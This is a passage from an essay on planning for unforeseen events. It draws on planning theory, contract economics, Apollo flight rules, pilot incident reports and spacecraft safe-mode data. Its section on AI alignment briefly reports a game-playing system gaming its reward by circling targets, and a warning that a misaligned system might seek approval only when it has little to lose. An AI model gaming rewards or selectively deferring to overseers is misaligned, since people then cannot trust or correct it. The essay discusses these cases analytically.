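The formula gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, which is manageable, but about 15 billion for 40. Some plans need far fewer gates, but plans so outnumber small circuits that almost no plan can have one. Making the robot's actions less precise does not help, because the calculation already assumes the least precise actions possible.

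Ginsberg gave the example of nine lettered blocks that should spell "fruitcake", which can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. He also thought a sensible person who had lost the same block to a baby twice would try something new, such as carrying both blocks together or locking the baby in the bathroom, and that the right choice might depend on whose baby it was. He doubted that any compact table could capture so many considerations.

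Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that the counting argument holds for arbitrary functions but not for real tasks, which have structure. By the same argument, vision would be impossible because an image has too many pixels. To demonstrate this, he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, Blockhead acted correctly in every arrangement using a decision circuit of only 152 gates.

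Blockhead keeps a few visual markers on the blocks that currently matter. It marks the bottom block of the stack to be copied, looks for another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and puts the block in place. Then it moves up one block and repeats. It never needs to distinguish the arrangements of the other blocks, because it clears away any that are in the way, however they are stacked.

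This shows that the number of possible situations is a poor guide to the size of a plan. It answers Ginsberg's wider point less convincingly, because the 152 gates exclude the visual system, which finds blocks by letter and stores the markers' locations. Ginsberg had already complained that another researcher solved the fruitcake problem by giving the robot sensors designed for it. Chapman replied that nearly all of Blockhead's visual operations were general and also found in people. But he called the system trivial, and stacking blocks beside an undisturbed pile is much more regular than dealing with the baby.

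Schoppers (1989) defended his plans on different grounds in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He described them as stored reactions to classes of situations, which use more memory so that the robot can respond sooner. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) noted that the two sides appeared to agree on a distinction between plans that specify an action for every situation and plans that store responses to only some.

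*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) later made the limits more exact. It considers universal plans that are small, respond quickly and always eventually reach the goal if it is reachable. It proves that no such plan exists for planning problems in general unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, collapses to one of its lower levels. Most theorists believe that it does not.

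The difficulty disappears if the plan may be either large or slow. A huge table can store the right action for every state and give it quickly. Alternatively, a small program can work out a shortest plan from the current state, perform its first action, and then replan from the new state. If the program didn't always find a shortest plan, it might never reach the goal. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, and there is also an irrelevant fan. If the program always plans to toggle the fan and then switch on the lamp, each plan would work if carried out in full. But because the program replans after the first action, it would switch the fan on and off forever.

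Chapman's reply is consistent with the proof, since a particular family of problems may have a compact plan even if planning problems in general do not. Jonsson and colleagues found a restricted but still hard class of problems for which small, fast plans exist if the executor can make random choices. Anyone who proposes a compact plan for every situation must therefore show what structure in the task makes it possible.

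### Plans with a limited number of branches

Ginsberg accepted that it is practical to prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and perhaps even the "vaguely likely ones", provided that the agent can replan when something else happens. The planner then has to choose which branches to include.

NASA had practical reasons to keep the number of branches small. Meuleau and Smith, who worked at one of its research centres, were considering daily plans for a Mars rover. Scientists and operations staff had to understand each plan and be able to change it. They also had to test it quickly against detailed models of sunlight, energy, temperature and terrain. The rover's storage and radio link were limited too.

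Even one branch can improve a plan's score a lot. In Meuleau and Smith's version of the tiger problem, listening loses 1 point, opening the tiger's door loses 10, and opening the other door earns 6. An agent that cannot branch does best by listening at every step, which scores −2 over two steps, because opening a door at random loses 2 points on average. With one branch, the agent can listen and then open the door away from the sound, which is safe 85% of the time. This scores an average of −1 + 0.85 × 6 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.6.

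One method finds the best plan with at most k branch points. It makes a copy of the planning problem for each number of branch points remaining, from k down to zero. Each time the plan branches on an observation, it moves to a copy with fewer branch points left. In the copy with none left, the plan can only follow a fixed sequence of actions. The method solves that copy first and uses the results to solve the others. Within each copy it works backwards from the final step, so it can discard a poor way of finishing the plan once, rather than in each of the thousands of complete plans that contain it. The calculation uses belief states because an executor that is not allowed to branch gets no benefit from observing the true state.

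Part of the difficulty is deciding where to put the branch points. Suppose the executor can make eight different observations and the plan may have five branch points. After using one, the program has 330 ways to divide the other four among the eight resulting branches. If the observation is a number, such as the battery level, the program can use two-way branches instead. It then has only 35 options to consider, because there are seven possible thresholds and five ways to divide the remaining branch points between the two branches. Conditions such as "if the battery is below 40 percent" are also easy for people to read.

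On the tiger problem and a small maze, the method was much faster than trying every plan. On a 10-by-10 grid, trying every plan was faster, because the agent could reach few of the squares in the time allowed and the method also did calculations for the rest.

A limit on branches makes a plan easier to read, but it can make the planning problem harder. *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Bonet, 2006) studies problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes and the executor can see everything. Limiting plans to k branch points raises the complexity of deciding whether a plan exists from EXP-complete to EXPSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is harder. An executor that may branch after every action always knows which state it is in, so the planner can consider one state at a time. Between permitted branch points, however, the executor must act without using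 what it sees, so the planner must find actions that work for a whole set of states.

Bonet's proof assumes that branching is a separate action in the plan, with its own preconditions and effects, and he left open whether the result holds without that assumption. The extra difficulty also depends on allowing extremely long plans. If every path through the plan must be reasonably short (polynomial in the size of the problem), the question with a fixed limit on branch points is at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy. Without the branch limit, the same question is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe is harder. The theory therefore gives little reason to avoid limiting branch points in plans short enough for a person to approve.

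A simpler method is to start with an ordinary plan and add branches where it is most likely to fail. *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (Drummond, Bresina and Swanson, 1994) developed this approach for an unattended telescope. Astronomers specified when the telescope could make each observation, and the scheduler narrowed these periods. The time needed to centre a star varied, so delays built up during the night until the next observation fell outside its permitted period and the schedule broke. Always allowing for the longest possible duration would have made branches unnecessary, but the telescope would have spent much of the night waiting.

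The program repeats four steps until the night begins:

1. Estimate the range of times at which each observation might start.
2. Find the point where the schedule is most likely to break.
3. Ask the scheduler for an alternative schedule from that point.
4. Add the alternative as a branch.

For example, suppose an observation starts at minute 9 and takes 10 minutes, give or take 2. It should end between minutes 17 and 21. If the next one must begin by minute 20, the program estimates a one-in-four chance that the schedule breaks at that point, and multiplies this by the chance that the telescope gets that far in the schedule.

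A typical night had about 10⁵⁷ possible schedules. The original schedule in the main test contained 116 actions. In simulations based on durations from real nights, it had a 40 percent chance of breaking 14 percent of the way through the night and a 40 percent chance of lasting until morning. Adding the first branch removed this early break, but the schedule could now break 25 percent of the way through. With ten branches, the schedule lasted through 96 percent of the night on average, and its size had grown only in proportion to the number of branches.

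This small number of branches was enough because the breaks clustered at a few points. Drummond and colleagues could find those points because they had records of how long observations took, which the owner of a new machine would not have. The simulation covered only one kind of surprise. When clouds or wind stopped the real telescope, it had to call the scheduler again. The program ranks breaks by probability alone, which suits a telescope that loses only observing time. If a machine's rarest fault is also its most dangerous, the approver would need to consider the size of the loss too.

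### Recent compact policies

Newer methods combine merging with a limit on size. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, the offline method from 2025 that builds policies by random simulation, also merges belief states that are only nearly the same. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard the tiger four more times on the left than on the right is 99.90 percent sure that the tiger is on the left. One more sound from the left raises this to 99.98 percent. The method merges two such beliefs if the total difference between their probabilities is below a chosen threshold. Once the policy reaches its maximum size, the program links each new belief to the closest existing one, even if the two are not very close.

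People can analyse and test the resulting graph before they load it into a machine. A higher threshold makes the graph smaller, but the executor will more often follow instructions worked out for a slightly different belief. In a large problem, the simulations may leave parts of the graph unfinished. If the executor reaches an unfinished part, it defaults to repeating the action with the least bad worst case, which in the tiger problem means listening forever. If it has enough computing power, it can instead switch to an online planner, which will probably do better but will take actions that nobody examined beforehand.

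## What to settle in advance and who decides the rest

When a plan can have only a few branches, the approver has to choose which events should get a branch and what the executor should do about everything else. Lawyers and economists have long studied the same choice, because laws and contracts cannot cover every situation either.

### When a branch is worth writing

As a simple break-even rule, a branch is worth writing if the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss the branch would prevent, exceeds the cost of writing, checking and maintaining it.

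Suppose the engineer expects to use her pump plan for ten years and sees a 30 percent chance of a flood in that time. Without instructions, a technician would end up with about £6,000 of damage. If a branch instructed him to cut the power from outside and fetch a portable pump, the damage would be £1,000. The branch would therefore save £5,000 in a flood, or 0.3 × £5,000 = £1,500 on average. It would cost £200 to write, £300 to check against the rest of the plan and £50 a year to keep up to date, or £1,000 over the ten years, so she should write it. Her estimate of the flood risk can be rough, because the branch saves more than it costs on average at any probability above £1,000/£5,000, or 20 percent.

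The loss that a branch prevents depends on what the executor would do without it. If the technician already had instructions to ring the duty manager, who could talk him through the flood and keep the damage to £2,500, the branch would prevent only another £1,500. The average saving would be £450, which is less than the branch costs. A good default response reduces the number of branches worth writing, so it makes sense to choose the default first.

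Later branches also tend to be less worthwhile, because they usually cover rarer events and somebody has to check each one against all the existing branches. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the effort of reading a clause matters as much as the effort of writing it. This matters especially when a computer program drafts the plan, since adding branches then takes almost no effort but the approver still has to read them.

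Economists have used such costs to explain why contracts leave things out. Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modelled how the cost of contingencies affects the contracts that consumers and producers choose. If every contingency costs something to include, an unlikely one may not be worth a clause. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, doubt that this is the whole explanation. They find it understandable that few contracts had a pandemic clause in 2020, but they knew of no rush to add one afterwards, even though people can now easily imagine another pandemic and could define one in a contract.

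They suggest that a clause for one event can make other events harder to handle. In their model, a buyer always wants a basic product and sometimes needs an add-on. If the contract fixes terms for the add-on in some situations and something else happens, the buyer and seller may each treat a different one of those situations as the precedent. Whoever feels short-changed then does only what the contract strictly requires, and both can end up worse off than under a simpler contract. The technician and the engineer are not bargaining over money, so the model does not apply to them directly. But a technician with a branch for a burst water pipe might well follow it when the liquid on the floor is not water.

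### Rules, standards and frequency

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule, such as "do not enter if the water is more than 5 cm deep", before people act. A court decides the content of a standard, such as "do not enter if it is unsafe", only when applying it to what somebody has already done. A rule takes more work to make than a standard but less to apply, so the choice depends largely on how often the situation arises.

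For example, suppose the engineer needs 20 hours to work out a safe depth for a rule, but only 2 hours to write a sensible standard. A technician then needs half an hour to apply the rule, or two and a half hours to judge the danger himself under the standard. The rule takes 18 more hours to write and saves 2 hours per flood, so it breaks even after nine floods. A company with hundreds of pumps may reach that number quickly, but the engineer with one pump probably never will.

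A rule can be worth writing even if it will probably never be needed, when stopping to think would be dangerous. NASA wrote many of Apollo's flight rules for failures that might never happen. Applying a standard instead would have taken time to think, and during a descent to the Moon that delay could have killed the crew.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. "Stay out of the water" is a short rule, while a long list of factors for the technician to weigh is still a standard. Simple rules often cover too much and too little at once. The water rule would keep the technician out of a room because of a spilt cup of tea, but let him into a dry room with a damaged live cable.

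*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) studies a similar trade-off between people who deal with each other repeatedly. In its example, an airport official should search a passenger's bag only if it is red. The employer can write that condition once, write a fresh instruction after seeing each passenger, or start with an unconditional instruction and add the condition later. Writing the condition once is best if it takes little effort to describe a red bag compared with describing the search repeatedly. It also becomes more attractive when circumstances vary more or the relationship lasts longer.

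The model can explain why some supply contracts in the US natural gas industry gained conditional clauses over the years. An approver could similarly answer questions as they arise and write a branch when one keeps coming up. However, the model assumes that the parties can always agree on new instructions after seeing the situation, which isn't possible here because the engineer is out of reach all evening.

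### Who holds the right to decide

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) divides the gaps in a contract into rigidity and discretion. A contract is rigid if it has too few conditions. The pump plan is rigid because it tells the technician to replace a blown fuse whether or not the room is flooded. A contract leaves discretion if it does not specify behaviour in enough detail, as with an order to "deal with the flood".

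Somebody has to decide what happens in these gaps. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) calls the right to do so the residual control right, and gives the example of a power plant built beside a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain so many impurities that "pure" is hard to define in the contract. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow it. The mine's owner can therefore demand a high price for switching to better coal.

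The plant's owner could have avoided this by buying the mine, because ownership would have given him the right to decide. But then the mine's manager would need his permission to try her own ideas, and he could take a share of the gain. She would therefore have less reason to look for improvements. An approver who keeps every unforeseen decision for herself may likewise discourage the executor from learning much about the installation.

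Control can also depend on events. Hart describes research on venture capital contracts, in which investors often gain control of the board or the votes if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. Such a clause has a trigger like any other branch, but it changes who decides without specifying what they should do. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud argue in *Satisficing Contracts* that naming the person who will decide lets people put off time-consuming deliberation until it is needed.

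Leaving the rest to someone's discretion works badly if that person has different interests. Hart's example is private prisons. Their contracts with the government covered food, hygiene and health care in some detail but were much less complete on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor could hire cheap, unqualified guards without breaking the contract.

### Writing instructions about outcomes

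*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) questions whether unforeseen events need to cause any difficulty. People who can't describe what will happen may still be able to foresee how good or bad the possible results are for each of them, and how likely. They can then write the contract in terms of these payoffs and fill in the physical details after the event.

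The parties must then report their payoffs honestly, and Hart uses the coal mine to explain a procedure that makes them do so. Suppose the mine's manager, whose payment depends on her costs, announces a cost of £60 a tonne. The power plant can challenge her by claiming that the true cost is £40. She then pays a large fine to a third party and chooses whether to supply coal at £50. If her true cost is £40, she gains by supplying it. Doing so proves that she lied, and the plant receives her fine. If her true cost is £60, she refuses, and the plant pays a fine for its false challenge. Since both sides can foresee this, the manager tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

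Critics focused on renegotiation. Two parties about to pay a fine to an outsider would both rather share the money, which weakens the threat of the fine. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) showed that if nothing can stop the parties from renegotiating, even the best contract loses its advantage over later bargaining as the number of possible trades grows. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) also built a model to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

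Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, replied that these results require parties who don't mind risk. If they dislike risk, the contract can replace the fine with a gamble in which the offender is equally likely to pay or receive a large sum. This punishes the offender without giving the other party anything on average.

Hart accepts much of the logic but knows of no real contract that uses such a procedure, and he concludes that people are not as rational as the theory requires. According to a VoxEU article on his work, however, mediators and ordinary dispute clauses do a similar job. Maskin himself concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs. Even if they can, they may still be unable to write useful conditions. *Unforeseen Contingencies* models cases where the best response is so sensitive to small details that no finite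 description comes close to capturing it.

A technician in a flooded building has no time for announcements and challenges, but the engineer who approves his plans can still give him instructions about outcomes in advance. Even if she never thought of floods, she can tell him to put people before the building and the building before the pump. She will have more trouble if she needs to put numbers on the outcomes, because if she didn't foresee a flood, she probably didn't foresee the risk of electrocution either.

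### The same gap in AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI systems trained with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Designers cannot anticipate every situation, so they should expect the formula to be incomplete, just as contracts are. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

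In one example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then meets a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need similar support from outside the reward function.

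They don't think designers can simply build in a fixed set of norms, or a penalty for disturbing things. The boxes might hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from text, so a robot controlled by one would probably recognise that people dislike broken vases. It would still need to know whether it may abandon the job, take a slower route or interrupt somebody to ask.

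### Improbable events and events nobody thought of

The robot's designers left out vases because they never thought of them, not because they judged them improbable, and the break-even rule cannot help with an event that is missing from the list. If the engineer considers a flood and leaves it out because it is unlikely, she can still check that her default response would cope with one, but she cannot do this for an event she has not thought of.

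Ordinary probability models start from a complete list of possible states, so an event outside the list has no probability, not even zero. Theorists call someone unaware of an event if she doesn't know whether it will happen and doesn't know that she doesn't know. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveys two approaches to modelling this. Epistemic models describe what people know and can think about, so they can represent an engineer whose list lacks water and a technician whose list includes it. Decision-theoretic models work from people's choices. For example, someone who pays to keep more options open than her list of events justifies may be allowing for surprises.

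People can also suspect that their list is incomplete. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart describe a model by Tirole in which the parties know that they may have overlooked a better design and can put effort into searching for one. If they search little, they will probably have to renegotiate. They may also search too much, because each wants to avoid a weak bargaining position later. Such models can represent the suspicion and the search, but they cannot identify the event that the parties overlooked. Dekel and colleagues also saw remaining obstacles to using models of unforeseen events in contract theory.

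Records can give the approver a rough idea of how often surprises occur. The engineer, for example, could estimate from the pump's log of twenty stoppages that about one in ten will be a surprise, but not how much damage it might do. The estimate helps show how much care the default response deserves.

### Four default responses

The best default depends mainly on whether the system can wait, whether the approver can answer in time, and how much harm inaction does.

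| Default response | What the executor does | When it is usually cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe hold | Puts the system in a stable state and waits for instructions | A stable state exists and waiting does little harm |
| Return to the approver | Reports the event and asks for a decision | The approver can answer soon and understand the situation from a report |
| General priority rule | Protects whatever ranks highest on a list | Waiting does harm, nobody can answer in time, and the ranking points to a clear action |
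| Executor's own judgement | Works out a response without further instructions | Waiting does harm, nobody can answer in time, the ranking does not settle the matter, and the executor is competent and shares the approver's aims |

Suppose the flood does £100 of damage an hour and the office opens in 12 hours. A safe hold then costs £1,200. The duty manager could give the right instructions within an hour, at a cost of £100 in damage and £50 for her time. If the technician acts on his own judgement, he stops the flood at once but has a 10 percent chance of making a £5,000 mistake, which costs £500 on average. A rule that puts people's safety first might halve that chance and so cut the average cost to £250.

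Ringing the manager is cheapest, but if she does not answer, the priority rule is next best. If the flood were a slow leak doing £10 of damage an hour, ringing the manager would cost £60 and a hold until the office opens would cost £120. The technician should still ring her first, but hold if she did not answer.

An executor can enter a safe hold without understanding what has happened, which is why spacecraft use one, called safe mode, when something goes wrong far from help. The hold must be a stable state, however. Stopping a pump in a flooding building doesn't qualify, because the water would keep rising.

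Each question takes up the approver's time, so she has to decide which matters are worth asking about. Armesto and Kolb propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. Their example is a travel agent that may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks about cases near the limit, and must not buy a ticket outside the envelope without approval. While it waits for an answer, it can place a temporary hold on a fare, which combines a question with something like a safe hold. The more serious the action, the more confident the agent must be that it is permitted. The envelope can also forbid combinations of individually permitted steps, such as drafting a payment and then approving it. Armesto and Kolb have not tested the proposal in experiments.

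Frequent questions might be a sign that an AI system shares its approver's aims, since a badly aligned system loses more when people overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss this possibility but warn that a badly aligned system could ask only when it has little to lose.

A priority rule still works when the approver has no idea what will happen, as long as she knows what she wants to protect. But a strict ranking can give absurd results, because the slightest risk to a person would outweigh any amount of damage to the building. It also doesn't help when two people are in danger and the technician can reach only one.

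An executor who is left to decide can use what he sees on the spot. *Flexible contracts* weighs this benefit against the drawback of relying on someone whose interests differ from the approver's, and finds that delegation becomes less worthwhile the more the executor dislikes risk. An approver can rely less on the executor's judgement by ranking the defaults and setting time limits. The engineer could tell the technician to stay out of any room that looks dangerous and ring the duty manager. If nobody answered within ten minutes, the technician would protect people first and the building second, and use his own judgement only for what those priorities left open.

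## How often prepared responses fitted in spaceflight and aviation records

The engineer could calculate her pump plan's coverage only because somebody had logged every stoppage. Spaceflight and aviation records partly serve the same purpose. They include NASA's estimate that Apollo's teams had a documented response for about 80 percent of the problems they met in flight, 107 reports from airline pilots, and a database of the times robotic spacecraft stopped and waited for help.

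### What the Apollo rules contained

According to Keyser, three levels of the organisation wrote Apollo's flight rules. NASA headquarters wrote general rules on how to prepare, coordinate and review all the others. The director of flight operations and the flight director, who led the control team during a mission, set policy in the flight operations rules. Individual flight controllers then wrote the rules for particular failures.

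Specialists at the space centre in Houston reviewed the drafts in their own areas. The flight director then led a NASA-wide review with the crew, the spacecraft programme office, the safety office and, where necessary, the contractors. New test results or failure analyses could still change a rule at that stage. The first issue of NASA's *Apollo 12 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) is dated 10 September, and revisions followed on 15 October and on 31 October, two weeks before launch.

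Kranz and Covington write in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program* that the detailed rules covered single failures of every spacecraft system. Each rule consisted of a condition, a ruling and any notes, and controllers recorded the reasoning behind it. Training staff introduced faults in simulations to test the rules. About 30 percent of the simulation time used mathematical models of the spacecraft, and the rest linked the controllers to a crew in a mission simulator.

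The right response to a failure often depended on when it happened. For example, the Apollo 11 telemetry rule covered both the powered descent and the period before it. If telemetry failed before the descent began, the crew would call it off and return to the vicinity of the command module.

Broader guidelines covered many kinds of failure, including those that no specific rule described. For the first five minutes of the powered descent, the lunar module could still return to orbit on its descent engine, so controllers preferred to abort if a system failed. After that, it had too little descent propellant to do so, and landing was usually better because the crew could take off again about two hours later. The delay gave everybody time to analyse the failure, and the crew could fly an ascent they had practised often. After the five-minute point, only a threat to the landing, the return to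 orbit or life support would justify an abort.

### The 80 percent estimate

Keyser reports that, before launch, staff had analysed about 80 percent of the problems Apollo met in flight, "both large and small", and had documented a course of action for them. Kranz and Covington give the same figure in almost the same words, but add that the teams had also simulated these problems. According to both accounts, staff readily solved the other 20 percent using the reasoning that had produced the rules.

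Neither account gives the number of problems, a list of them or a method of counting. All three men worked at the Houston centre that controlled the flights, so they were well placed to know how the missions had gone, but they were also describing their own organisation's success. The figure may not cover the whole programme. Kranz and Covington mention no flight after Apollo 12, and Keyser, writing in 1974, gives no sign that anyone had counted again. If the estimate dates from before April 1970, it leaves out Apollo 13, whose crew had to use the lunar module as a lifeboat after an oxygen tank failed.

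It is also unclear what counted as a problem. Keyser applies the 80 percent to "problems" in one place and to "failures" in another, and a problem could be as small as a faulty reading. Suppose a programme has 90 minor problems and 10 dangerous ones. Its coverage would be 80 percent whether it had documented responses to 78 of the minor problems and 2 of the dangerous ones, or to 70 of the minor problems and all 10 dangerous ones. An approver would much prefer the second case, but she cannot tell from the published figure which one Apollo resembled.

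A documented response also has to fit the circumstances. In his summary, Keyser credits the rules with "prompt and accurate" action in 80 percent of failures, but he does not show case by case that the crew took the documented action or that it worked.

The figure is therefore an informed estimate, and it makes it plausible that thorough preparation can cover most ordinary faults. But this preparation was unusually thorough. Kranz and Covington write that the flight control organisation devoted most of its time and resources to planning and training before each mission. An approver who has less time, or knows her machine less well, can't assume that her plan will reach 80 percent.

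### The Apollo 12 lightning strike

Lightning struck Apollo 12 on 14 November 1969, 36.5 seconds after lift-off, and disconnected all three fuel cells, which supplied most of the spacecraft's electricity. Two batteries took over the main loads, but the voltage dropped, and the unit that processed most of the electrical measurements switched off, as designed for low voltage. Controllers lost telemetry and at first blamed the rocket's exhaust. They abandoned that theory when the crew reported warning lights.

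At 52 seconds, the crew reported that they had also lost the platform, the spacecraft's reference for its orientation. The telemetry signal returned at 60 seconds, but John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical system, still had too little information to diagnose the fault. He asked the crew to switch to the backup unit for processing measurements. They did so at 98 seconds, and his display then showed that the fuel cells were disconnected. The crew reconnected two of them by 144 seconds and the third by 171 seconds. The spacecraft reached the correct orbit, and the mission continued.

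Kranz and Covington credit this recovery to planning, training and well-designed displays. The detailed rules they describe were for single failures, and they cite none for losing all three fuel cells and the telemetry together. But the crew and controllers already knew how to switch to the backup unit and reset a fuel cell. An analyst could count the event as covered because each repair was familiar, or as uncovered because the combination was new. A few such choices could noticeably change a figure like 80 percent.

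The general guidelines may also have helped. Where possible, ground controllers were to base any abort request on two independent indications of the failure, and a loss of telemetry alone would not have met that standard. The flight director could also take any action he considered necessary after analysing the situation.

Even a perfect rule for disconnected fuel cells would have been of little use to the controllers at first, because they could not see that the cells had disconnected. They could tell which response to use only after Aaron asked for the backup unit.

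### Flight rules since Apollo

NASA continued to use flight rules on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) describes four volumes of rules that applied to all flights. One covered the Shuttle, one the station, one their joint operations, and one the Russian spacecraft that visited the station.

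Many of these rules began as hazard reports. For example, exhaust from the Shuttle's thrusters could damage the station's solar panels during docking. A procedure instructed the crew to turn the panels away, a flight rule required someone to verify that they had turned, and training taught the crew to check them again before the Shuttle came within 400 feet. Another rule required a docked Shuttle to keep enough propellant to leave and return to the nearest landing site, which the crew might need to do in many different emergencies.

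Flight directors also kept standing instructions for maintaining the rules. NASA's *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006) has a section on how staff generate and control the rules, and planning checklists that include flight-specific rules.

By 2012, the station's teams were using a short-term plan and crew procedures, both of which had to stay within limits set by flight rules. *Minimum Equipment Lists, Flight Rules and ... Past, Present and Future* describes this arrangement and proposes software that would help a distant crew follow the rules with little support from the ground. Such software could find the relevant rule quickly, but the crew would still need a way to deal with an event that no rule covered.

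### What 107 pilot reports can show

In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) studied how airline pilots' non-normal checklists worked in practice. They searched the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and others can voluntarily report incidents, and found just over 250 reports filed between January 1999 and July 2000. They kept 107 of these, and most of the others were about pilots who had strayed from an assigned heading or course.

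A team of researchers and airline pilots looked for common themes in the reports. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a later paper by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), divided the events into "textbook" emergencies and all others. A textbook emergency generally involved only one malfunction, which pilots had practised thoroughly in a simulator and which had a good checklist.

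| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 7% |

These percentages do not describe airline flying as a whole because, as Burian and colleagues caution, people usually file reports when something has gone wrong. Filing can also protect a pilot from penalties, and *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance* notes that pilots are less likely to report incidents for which they don't need this protection. ASRS treats its totals as a lower limit on the true number of events and considers the written accounts more valuable than the counts.

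Suppose, as a made-up example, that pilots report one in 100 of the emergencies that go well and half of those that go badly. The 19 reports of textbook emergencies that went well and the 3 of those that went badly would then represent 1,900 and 6 events, a success rate of 99.7 percent. For other emergencies, the 6 reports of success and 79 of failure would represent 600 and 158 events, a success rate of 79 percent. Textbook emergencies would still go better, but pilots would also handle most of the others well.

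This calculation assumes that pilots are equally willing to report both types of emergency. It also uses the reviewers' categories, which partly overlap. An event counted as textbook only if it had a good checklist, and Burian and Barshi describe the well-handled events as ones in which pilots used well-written procedures as intended. An event with a bad checklist would therefore tend to fall into both the "other" row and the "not handled well" column. This would widen the gap even if pilots flew equally well in both types of emergency.

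"Not handled well" includes mistakes by the pilots, poor responses by other people, such as air traffic controllers, and problems with the documents the crew had to use. Nobody checked the pilots' accounts of what happened.

The 22 textbook events out of 107 also do not show that suitable checklists existed in only 21 percent of events, because an event with two failures might have had a suitable checklist for each and still counted as non-textbook. The study gives better evidence of how prepared responses go wrong than of how often they fit.

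Some crews had no checklist for their problem. One pilot whose landing gear would not retract thought a checklist might have made the fault easy to fix. Others had a checklist that applied to a different phase of flight. A crew that lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing tried to use a procedure designed for use in flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. On another type of aircraft, the smoke checklist included a step to switch off a fan that provided the main equipment cooling on the ground. This caused no difficulty in flight but led to overheating on the ground.

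Documents could also contradict each other. One crew looked up an alert before take-off and found it listed in the abnormal checklist as a maintenance matter. After take-off, they consulted the minimum equipment list and learned that they should not have departed. Both documents contained a prepared response, but once the crew had found the first, they had no reason to look for the second.

Burian and colleagues don't think longer handbooks would solve the problem, because a handbook for every possible situation would be so large that pilots would struggle to find the right page. Checklists for several unrelated failures at once might also be impossible to write. In training, crews rarely if ever faced a simulated problem with no checklist, and the checklists they practised usually worked, so they had little preparation for deciding that a procedure didn't fit.

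*A review of in-flight emergencies in the ASRS data base* examined 154 emergencies from the same reporting system and attributed nearly half to aircraft subsystems. The others included cases of pilots without the necessary clearance or qualification flying in conditions that required instruments. A handbook organised by aircraft system could cover every component and still offer little help in such cases.

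### Safe mode as a record of the safe hold

In safe mode, a robotic spacecraft switches off non-essential equipment, keeps its power and temperature stable, and can still receive commands. *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the Cassini mission, explains that the Saturn orbiter entered safe mode whenever it detected a condition that required action from the ground.

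The fullest statistics come from a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, which NASA launched in 1989. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted statistical curves to these records:

| Measure | Result from the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Average time between events | 245 days |
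| Chance that the next event comes within 400 days | 80% |
| Average recovery time | About 56 hours |
| Chance of recovery within 72 hours | 71.5% |

These averages imply that a typical spacecraft spends about 1 percent of its time recovering from safe mode. That is little time to lose to a default response, although the figure leaves out some of the time lost before controllers notice. Pujari and colleagues also simulated a six-year Mars mission on which controllers contacted the spacecraft every three days. In 99.7 percent of the simulated missions, the spacecraft lost no more than about 82 to 85 days (just under 4 percent of the mission), depending on the model.

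Individual spacecraft differed widely from the averages. JPL counted only two safe mode events in Cassini's first six years or slightly more at Saturn, while the average rate of one every 245 days would have produced about nine. One Mars spacecraft in the database averaged 186 days between events and took 76 hours to recover.

The records also have gaps. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) excludes chains in which one safe-mode event leads to another, and all of Galileo's recovery times. It treats the remaining events as independent and drawn from a single population. According to the 2019 paper, some recovery times rest partly on subjective judgements, and some missions documented their recovery times poorly.

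The causes of safe mode entries include hardware, software, the space environment and mistakes in operations, and some remain unknown. A spacecraft may enter safe mode because it has no other response to a real fault, or because it has misread a harmless condition. The database does not count faults that spacecraft handled on their own without entering safe mode, so it shows how often they used safe mode but not what share of faults their other branches covered.

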